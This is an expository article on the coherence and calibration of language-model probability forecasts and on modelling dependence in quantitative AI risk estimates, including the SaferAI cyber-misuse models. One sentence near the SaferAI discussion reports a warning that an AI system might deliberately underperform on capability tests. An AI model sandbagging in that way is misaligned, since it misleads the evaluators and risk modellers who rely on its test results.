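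A language model's probabilities depend on how the researcher obtains them, so a test of them applies only to the method used. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, asked Qwen3.8-27B whether a label applied to a text and, separately, whether it didn't. The sum of the two probabilities differed from 1 by 0.29 on average when the researchers read them from the model's next-word probabilities, and by 0.12 when the model wrote them out.

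### Earlier consistency checks

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, introduced the use of guaranteed betting profits to evaluate language-model forecasts. (The general idea of grading incoherence by the size of a Dutch book is older, and *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) traces it to Schervish and colleagues.) Instead of testing a whole set of events at once, they used ten separate rules. Three of them are:

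- Negation: P(A) + P(not A) = 1.
- Conjunction: P(A and B) lies within the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds.
- Conditional: P(A) · P(B given A) = P(A and B).

A check counted as failed when the violation was at least as serious as giving probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6 to an event and its negation. On questions from forecasting platforms, OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, failed 58% of the negation checks, 24% of the conjunction checks and 41% of the conditional checks. The conjunction rule is easy to satisfy because it allows a wide range of answers.

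Forecasters with larger violations of the conditional rule also tended to be less accurate. The correlation between violation size and Brier score was 0.92 on the platform questions and 0.71 on questions written from news articles. For violations of the negation rule, the correlation was 0.60 on the platform questions and −0.36 on the news questions. Paleka and colleagues caution that they tested few forecasters and that better models may simply be both more accurate and more consistent.

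Paleka and colleagues tested whether making a model's forecasts more consistent also makes them more accurate. They asked the model related questions and adjusted its answers to be consistent. The adjusted forecasts followed the consistency rules used for the adjustment more closely, but they did not reliably follow other rules better or become more accurate.

### Making linked forecasts consistent

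Finding an inconsistency doesn't show which forecast is wrong. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, give the example of a model that assigns a 40% chance to a candidate winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance to the candidate winning by at least 5%. The nearest consistent answer is 45% for both. If the true chances are 40% and 30%, this correction makes the first forecast worse.

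Replacing a pair of inconsistent forecasts with the nearest consistent pair can't increase their total squared error, though it can increase the error on the one question that matters to the user. The total can't rise because the set of consistent forecasts is convex and contains every possible combination of outcomes, and moving to the nearest point of a convex set brings a forecast closer to every point in the set.

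Yuan and colleagues use the reasoning behind the forecasts to decide which to trust. For each question, one language model writes linked questions, and GPT-5.1 forecasts them all using web searches. A smaller model then reads the questions, forecasts and written reasoning and produces new probabilities. The researchers trained it to lower the Brier score and inconsistency while staying close to the original forecasts.

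The Brier score fell from 0.152 to 0.138 on 1,587 later questions. The table compares the method with variants and simpler alternatives. Partition violations occur when the probabilities of mutually exclusive events that cover all possibilities don't add up to 1. Nesting violations occur when an event gets a higher probability than one it implies.

| Method | Brier score | Partition violations | Nesting violations |
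|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| Trained without a penalty for inconsistency | −9.7% | −52% | −37% |
| Given ten forecasts of one question instead of linked questions | −8.9% | −58% | −50% |
| Without the written reasoning | −2.7% | −82% | −79% |
| Average of ten forecasts | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
| Nearest consistent forecasts | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1 asked to reconcile its forecasts | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |

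The full method greatly improved both accuracy and consistency, but the second and third rows suggest that one gain did not cause the other. Removing the penalty, or all the linked questions, did not significantly change the Brier score. Most of the accuracy gain seems to come from a trained model that reads the reasoning behind several forecasts. Even the simple average of ten forecasts was not significantly less accurate than the full method.

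Training on forecasting outcomes may also improve coherence as a side effect. Chandak and colleagues found in 2025 that reinforcement learning on these outcomes reduced coherence violations on Paleka and colleagues' benchmark, according to *Revealed Rationality* (2026), which proposes Dutch-book penalties for training.

The method of Yuan and colleagues covers only negations, partitions and nested events. It doesn't cover conjunctions of different events, so it neither checks nor repairs the dependence that a model's stated probabilities imply between those events.

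### Coherent forecasts can be jointly miscalibrated

Coherent probabilities can still misstate the dependence between events. In the earlier example of two risks with a 10% chance each, a model that always multiplies its probabilities would give a 1% chance that both cross their thresholds. Its answers come from a valid joint distribution, so they pass all ten rules and allow no Dutch book, and each risk crosses its threshold as often as stated. But under the normal copula with correlation 0.5, both cross more than three times as often as the model states.

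Probabilities for linked events can also be calibrated separately but contradict each other. Kato (2026), in *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence*, describes a forecaster who always knows whether event A will happen and states 1 or 0 for it, but always states 0.5 for "not A". If A happens half the time, both sets of answers are calibrated, because "not A" happens in half of the cases that receive 0.5. Yet the two probabilities always add up to 0.5 or 1.5 instead of 1.

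In that example, the inconsistencies cancel on average, and Kato proves that they must if each answer is calibrated. An inconsistency that remains on average therefore shows miscalibration, even when the outcomes are unknown. Li and colleagues found one in Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text. For each of 160 texts, they asked Jev separately for the probability of each of three labels, exactly one of which applied. The three probabilities added up to 1.14 on average. The labels' true frequencies must add up to 1 whichever labels were correct, so Jev overstated the probability of a label by about 5 percentage points on average.

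Kato extended this argument into a statistical test and applied it to Jev and three other systems on two data sets. Seven of the eight combinations of system and data set reached the final test, and all seven showed miscalibration, with lower bounds on the average calibration error between 0.03 and 0.19. The test can't certify good calibration, because the model that always multiplies would get a lower bound of zero, as would a model whose coherent answers were unrelated to the facts.

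### Testing the dependence with outcomes

An analyst needs a joint forecast and observed outcomes to check whether a model's stated probabilities reflect how events are linked. For two events, if the model has already given a probability for each, the analyst can complete the joint forecast by asking for either the probability that both happen or the probability that the second happens if the first does.

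An analyst can ask a model for the probability that both events happen or for the probability of the second given the first. The two questions are equivalent for a coherent forecaster, but o1-mini's failures on the conditional rule show that a model may give incompatible answers, so the analyst should choose one form in advance. Every question about both events can eventually be scored, but if the first event has a 10% chance, about 900 of 1,000 conditional questions will never be scored because their condition isn't met.

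A joint Brier score can compare forecasts of linked events. *RevealBelief* (Wang, Wang and Cai, 2026) computes it by adding the squared errors over every possible pattern of answers. Suppose two events each have a 50% chance and always happen together. A forecaster who treats them as independent gives each of the four patterns a 25% chance and scores 0.75. A forecaster who knows they are linked gives a 50% chance to both events happening and 50% to neither happening, and scores 0.5. Both forecasters have a Brier score of 0.25 on each event alone.

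Wang and colleagues use this score to train a system that answers questions about partly hidden rooms. The system draws 1,024 possible rooms and answers each question with the share of rooms in which the statement is true. All its answers come from the same set of rooms, so they are guaranteed to be coherent. Adding the joint score to training also slightly improved the Brier score on single questions, from 0.135 to 0.131.

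With more events, the number that occur is a convenient summary for a PIT check. Suppose an analyst has many sets of ten linked questions, and a model gives every event a 20% chance. In half of the sets, conditions are favourable and each event really has a 35% chance. In the other half, each has a 5% chance. Overall, each event happens 20% of the time, so the single forecasts look calibrated. The number of events per set shows the problem:

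| Events that occur | Forecast if independent | Actual frequency |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 31% |
| 1 to 4 | 86% | 57% |
| 5 or more | 3% | 12% |

About 29% of the randomised PIT values fall in the lowest tenth and 22% in the highest, which gives a clear U shape. With 25 independent sets, a test that only counted the sets with no events would have about 80% power to detect this error.

The check requires a forecast distribution for the number of events. A full joint forecast for ten yes-or-no events consists of 1,023 separate probabilities, which is too many to ask for. The analyst can instead ask the model for the probability of each total from 0 to 10, or ask only about pairs. If pᵢ is the stated chance of event i and pᵢⱼ the stated chance that both i and j happen, the number of events has a forecast variance of

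Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + 2 Σ (pᵢⱼ − pᵢpⱼ)

where the second sum runs over the 45 pairs. The analyst compares this with the average squared difference between the actual and expected numbers. In the example, a model that assumes independence implies a variance of 1.6, while the actual figure is 3.6.

Positive dependence within some pairs of events can hide negative dependence within others. For example, a recession and a stock-market record rarely coincide, so an analyst interested in economic trouble should count the absence of a record, so that the linked outcomes tend to occur together.

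Incoherent answers don't define a forecast variance or a PIT. The analyst can replace them with the nearest coherent set of probabilities or ask all the questions in one conversation. Either step changes the forecaster under test, so a good result would not apply to a user who asks the same questions one at a time.

### Combined questions in ForecastBench

ForecastBench is a public test of forecasting ability. When Karger, Chen and colleagues described it in *ForecastBench* (2024), half of each set of 1,000 questions combined two others from the same set. Models gave a probability for each of the four combinations: both events, only the first, only the second, or neither. One example pairs a record high for the S&P 500 stock index with a US recession, and a good forecast must account for the dependence between the two.

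Models from 2024 did especially badly on these questions. Excluding the questions, the Brier score was 0.096 for superforecasters (people with an excellent forecasting record) and 0.122 for the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Including them, the scores were 0.076 for superforecasters and 0.130 for the best model, GPT-4o. The increase in the best model's score is more striking because scores on combinations tend to be lower, since only one of the four combinations can happen.

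These results are weak evidence about dependence, though, because Karger and colleagues never asked the superforecasters about combinations. They multiplied the forecasts for the single events, so the better score came from treating the events as independent. The models may have done worse because their single forecasts were worse, because their four answers were incoherent, or because they misjudged the dependence. Many pairs may also have been nearly independent. Paleka and colleagues, by contrast, had a language model rate how relevant candidate questions were to each other, and kept the 200 highest-rated combinations for each rule.

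The same data allow a more informative comparison, because each model also forecast the two events in a pair separately. An analyst could score both the model's four stated probabilities for a pair and the four products of its single forecasts. If the stated probabilities scored better on related pairs, the model would have useful knowledge of the dependence. If the products scored better, a user would get better forecasts by asking only about single events and multiplying the answers. The comparison would have to be repeated for newer models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that charts the ForecastBench leaderboard, shows an overall score and separate scores for questions from prediction markets and from databases, but none of these measures how well a model judges dependence.

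## Risk estimates built from linked uncertain steps

Quantitative models of AI risk often divide a harmful event into steps and multiply their probabilities. For example, *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a formula by Wisakanto and colleagues with three factors: the chance that a dangerous capability exists, the chance that someone misuses it if it exists, and the chance that the misuse causes harm.

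Each factor is conditional on the ones before it, so multiplying them is valid even if the steps depend on one another. But nobody knows the factors exactly, so modellers give each one a distribution, and their errors on different factors may be linked. For example, someone who underestimates attackers' skill will probably underestimate their chance of success at every step.

### The product of two uncertain probabilities

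Suppose an attack succeeds only if two steps do. Let p₁ and p₂ be the true success rates of the steps, which the forecaster doesn't know. If the forecaster's distributions for them have means μ₁ and μ₂, standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ and correlation ρ, the expected product is

E[p₁p₂] = μ₁μ₂ + ρσ₁σ₂

If two uncertain quantities each have a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.1, their expected product is 0.010 when they are independent and 0.018 when their correlation is 0.8. With standard deviations of 0.03, the same correlation raises the expected product only to 0.0107. Dependence changes the expected product most when the standard deviations are large relative to the means.

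The upper tail changes more than the mean, as a simulation shows. Let each success rate follow a Beta distribution with parameters 0.8 and 7.2. This gives the required mean and standard deviation. For each trial, the analyst draws p₁, then sets p₂ equal to p₁ with probability 0.8 and otherwise draws it afresh, which produces a correlation of exactly 0.8. With enough trials, the results approach these values:

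| Success rate of the whole attack | Independent | Correlation 0.8 | Always equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 1.0% | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| 95th percentile | 4.2% | 8.4% | 9.4% |
| Chance that it exceeds 5% | 3.6% | 10.1% | 11.7% |
| Chance that it exceeds 10% | 0.6% | 3.7% | 4.5% |

The correlation nearly doubles the expected value but makes a success rate above 10% about six times as likely. Another copula with the same correlation would give the same expected value but a different tail. The effect on the expected value grows with the number of steps. With five such steps, the expected product is 77 times as large when the rates are always equal as when they are independent.

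When an attacker has alternative routes, ignoring a positive correlation between the uncertainties overstates the chance of success, just as it overstated the chance that at least one of two risks crosses its threshold. If either of the two steps is enough, and their outcomes are independent once the rates are known, the expected chance of success is 0.1 + 0.1 − E[p₁p₂]. This is 19.0% if the uncertainties are independent and 18.2% if their correlation is 0.8.

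Other fields have dealt with this problem for decades. Guidance for nuclear risk analysis from EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, calls it the state-of-knowledge correlation. For example, if an analyst uses one uncertain failure rate for two identical valves, any error in that rate affects both. Components can also fail together because of a shared event. *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis* (Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues, 2004) lists causes such as fire, flooding and vibration, and notes that failures with a common cause can often outweigh random ones.

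### What an expert's conditional probability includes

Whether the analyst needs to add a correlation depends on how experts interpret the question. Suppose an expert gives the first step a 10% chance and must then state the chance that the second succeeds if the first does. Success at the first step is evidence that the attacker is skilled or the defences are weak. With a correlation of 0.8, an expert who takes this evidence into account should answer 0.018/0.1, or 18%. Multiplying 10% by 18% gives the correct 1.8% chance that both steps succeed, without further adjustment.

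The expert might instead describe the second step's success rate among attackers who reach it, with a mean of 10% and a wide interval. The analyst then has to model the correlation separately. Adding a correlation to the first kind of answer would count the dependence twice.

### Sampling one expert at a time

The most detailed public attempt comes from SaferAI, a non-profit organisation that works on AI risk management. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out the method, and Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, apply it to nine types of cyber attack. Each model has the same basic structure:

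expected annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The chance that an attack succeeds is the product of the probabilities of success at each step. Experts estimate each factor for AI systems of different abilities, measured by the hardest benchmark task each system can solve. They give a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and how confident they are that the true value lies in that range. The researchers fit Beta distributions to the probabilities and PERT distributions, a rescaled kind of Beta, to quantities such as the number of attackers.

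Each trial of the simulation then picks one expert at random and draws every factor from that expert's distributions. If the experts who consider one step easy also consider the next one easy, the simulated factors rise and fall together. The simulation also preserves any disagreement among experts about which step is the obstacle. Picking a new expert for each factor would remove both patterns.

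The covariance between two factors has two parts:

Cov(p₁, p₂) = covariance between the experts' means + average covariance within one expert's beliefs

The scheme captures the first part. It sets the second part to zero once the expert and the AI system's ability are fixed, because the experts give a separate interval for each factor and no correlations. Suppose half the experts expect each of the two steps to succeed 5% of the time and half expect 15%, and the pooled standard deviation is still 0.1 for each step. Sampling one expert at a time gives an expected product of 0.0125, compared with 0.010 if each factor came from a separately chosen random expert. If each expert's uncertainties about the two steps also had a correlation of 0.8, the correct value would be 0.0185.

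Neither part reflects an error that all the experts share. Such errors are a particular concern for eight of the nine attack types, for which the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulated all five experts. The simulated experts' estimates varied less than those of the nine human experts who worked on the remaining type.

The AI system's ability could be another source of dependence, because if the analyst entered an uncertain benchmark score, every factor that depends on the score would move with it. The published results fix ability at one of two levels, the state of the art in 2025 or a perfect benchmark score, so they don't include uncertainty about ability. The models use two benchmarks, and entering uncertain scores for both would require a joint forecast of the two.

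Murray and colleagues acknowledge several of these gaps. They say they don't model the covariance between the number of attackers and the chance of success, although a better chance should attract more attackers. They also warn that tests might underestimate an AI system's abilities because the testers put in too little effort or the system deliberately underperforms. Underestimating those abilities would introduce the same error into all the risk models, making them too optimistic.

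### Copulas for AI risk

Both SaferAI papers use Bayesian networks, which represent dependence by giving linked events a common cause in a diagram. Touzet and colleagues recommend these networks when the modeller can name the cause, and suggest copulas for dependence with no known causal explanation. The methodology paper also mentions copulas, but its authors chose not to use them in the cyber models to keep the models simple.

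*Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) models a hypothetical delivery business with three stages: forecasting demand, picking goods in a warehouse and delivering them. Without AI, the forecast error is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 15, the picking time averages 10 and the delivery time about 3. A normal copula links these three quantities, and the total is their sum. In the AI versions, each stage usually performs better but has a small chance of a different, possibly much worse, result.

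| Version | Mean total | Chance that total exceeds 30 | 95th percentile | Average of the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 12.97 | 17% | 42.84 | 50.45 |
| AI in one stage | 10.86 | 11% | 37.78 | 44.82 |
| AI in all stages | 11.83 | 5% | 30.58 | 63.09 |

Using AI everywhere makes moderately bad totals rarer but the worst ones more severe. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dependence, because the AI versions have different marginals. For the version without AI, the stated distributions imply that under independence about 14% of totals would exceed 30, the 95th percentile would be about 39, and the worst 5% would average about 46. The copula therefore raises the 95th percentile and the average of the worst 5% by roughly a tenth.

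The example is not based on data, and its total adds a percentage error, which can be negative, to two durations. Perrier also models the business with a Markov chain, in which each stage can work normally or have a minor or major failure. In that model, using AI in all stages raises the mean total instead of lowering it, so the conclusion about AI depends on how the modeller represents failures and the links between them.

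The choice of copula is also a judgement, and it especially affects estimates of risks that combine through several levels, such as losses within departments and then across a company. *Explicit Finite-Sum Tail Risk Measures for Hierarchical Market--Credit Copula Aggregation* (2026) finds that diversification continues to reduce extreme losses under a normal copula, but that a copula with dependence in the upper tail can amplify them at each level.

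### Why there are no PIT values for the worst outcomes

A PIT value can only be computed once an outcome is observed, and the most severe outcomes in these models are rare or have never occurred. A run of years without a catastrophe is some evidence, but it hardly helps to choose between assumptions about dependence. The probability of ten years without a catastrophe is 90% if the annual chance of one is 1.0%, and 83% if it is 1.8%. Telling these two rates apart with 80% power would take about 1,300 independent years of observations.

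If the annual chance of an event was constant, thirty years without one put a 95% upper limit of about 10% on that chance. That limit doesn't apply after AI has made the event easier to cause.

The SaferAI models give a distribution for the *expected* annual damage. That distribution leaves out random variation from year to year, so it isn't a forecast of the actual damage, even when damage occurs every year. Suppose we know that an event has a 2% chance each year and costs $1 billion. The expected annual damage is exactly $20 million, but the actual damage is always either zero or $1 billion. To get a valid PIT, the analyst would have to simulate the year's events as well as the uncertain factors.

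### Partial substitutes

Some intermediate quantities can be checked against outcomes. Murray and colleagues propose registering predictions in advance for uplift studies, which compare people's performance on a task with and without AI. They also suggest comparing predicted changes in the number of attempts per attacker with data from security companies. These data are incomplete because victims don't detect or report every attack. AI abilities also change so quickly that it is hard to attribute a trend to one level of ability.

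Checking each factor separately would leave the dependence between factors untested. To test it, the analyst needs the errors on two factors, such as the success rates of two consecutive steps, from the same attack type and period. Nine attack types would provide at most nine pairs per period. If the nine pairs were independent and had a sample correlation of 0.8, the 95% interval for the true correlation would run from 0.29 to 0.96. In practice the pairs would share experts and AI systems, so the interval should be wider.

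Analysts can also test the forecasters on related questions that have already resolved or soon will, such as benchmark scores or incident counts. Joint forecasts of these would show whether the experts tend to misjudge linked quantities together. Good results on frequent events would be only weak evidence about catastrophes, because experts rarely get feedback on catastrophe forecasts.

Checks of agreement and plausibility are easier than checks against outcomes, but weaker. In one, the SaferAI researchers secretly altered three of 12 probabilities before an expert reviewed them, and the expert objected to all three. This shows that the expert noticed implausible steps, but not whether the errors in plausible ones were linked. Coherence can also be checked without outcomes, but a coherent model may still have the wrong dependence between steps.

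Two groups can also agree on individual steps and still disagree about the total. For the attack type that both groups assessed, the simulated experts gave probabilities within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. When the estimates were multiplied together, the two groups' figures for how much AI increased the total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten.

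If neither data nor experts can determine the dependence, the analyst can report results under several assumptions about it. Ferson and colleagues recommend calculating bounds instead of assuming independence by default. For the two Beta distributions above, the expected product must lie between about 0.003 and 0.020. *Hidden Dependence and Aggregate Tail Risk* (2026) studies the corresponding worst case for tail risks and warns that methods based on correlations can severely underestimate these risks.

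A range also shows whether the assumption about dependence matters to a decision. Suppose a regulator accepts a system only if there is less than a 5% chance that an attack's success rate exceeds 5%. The simulated system passes if the uncertainties are independent (3.6%) but fails if their correlation is 0.8 (10.1%). The range covers only uncertainty about dependence, so the true risk may lie outside it if the marginals are wrong or the model omits a route to harm. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, treats such omissions as a separate kind of uncertainty, and its guidance includes monitoring and corrective action as a response.

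### Whether to publish the estimates

The main argument for publishing numerical estimates is that they make it easier to see where experts disagree. Two experts may both say that AI "significantly" increases a risk when one means by 20% and the other means tenfold. Murray and colleagues hope that critics will identify the particular estimates they dispute. They also point out that the nuclear and aviation industries took decades to refine their methods. If the estimates weren't published, people would still have to decide whether to release a system, and they would base that decision on estimates that nobody else could inspect.

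The main argument against such estimates is that readers may trust a precise number more than it deserves, which Touzet and colleagues call quantitative bias. The cyber results could mislead readers in this way. In the models, the best AI of 2025 *reduced* the expected damage for two of the nine attack types. This was partly because the simulated experts expected the tools to hinder some attackers, and partly because their intervals were narrower and more symmetrical than those in the baseline estimates, which lowered the average. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions.

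They consider the results more suitable for comparisons, such as which risks AI increases most. Errors about dependence can cancel in a comparison, but only if they are similar on both sides. Suppose AI raises the mean success rate of each of two steps from 5% to 10%. If the uncertainties are independent both with and without AI, the expected chance that both steps succeed rises fourfold, from 0.25% to 1.0%. If relying on the same AI system gives the two rates a correlation of 0.8, and each has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the chance rises to 1.8%, or about sevenfold.

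The case for publishing is stronger if modellers release the simulated draws with all the factors from each trial kept together. Readers could then replace the dependence between factors with their own assumptions, and anyone could check the original joint forecast as the intermediate quantities become known. Publishing only the total, or a separate interval for each factor, would make both impossible.
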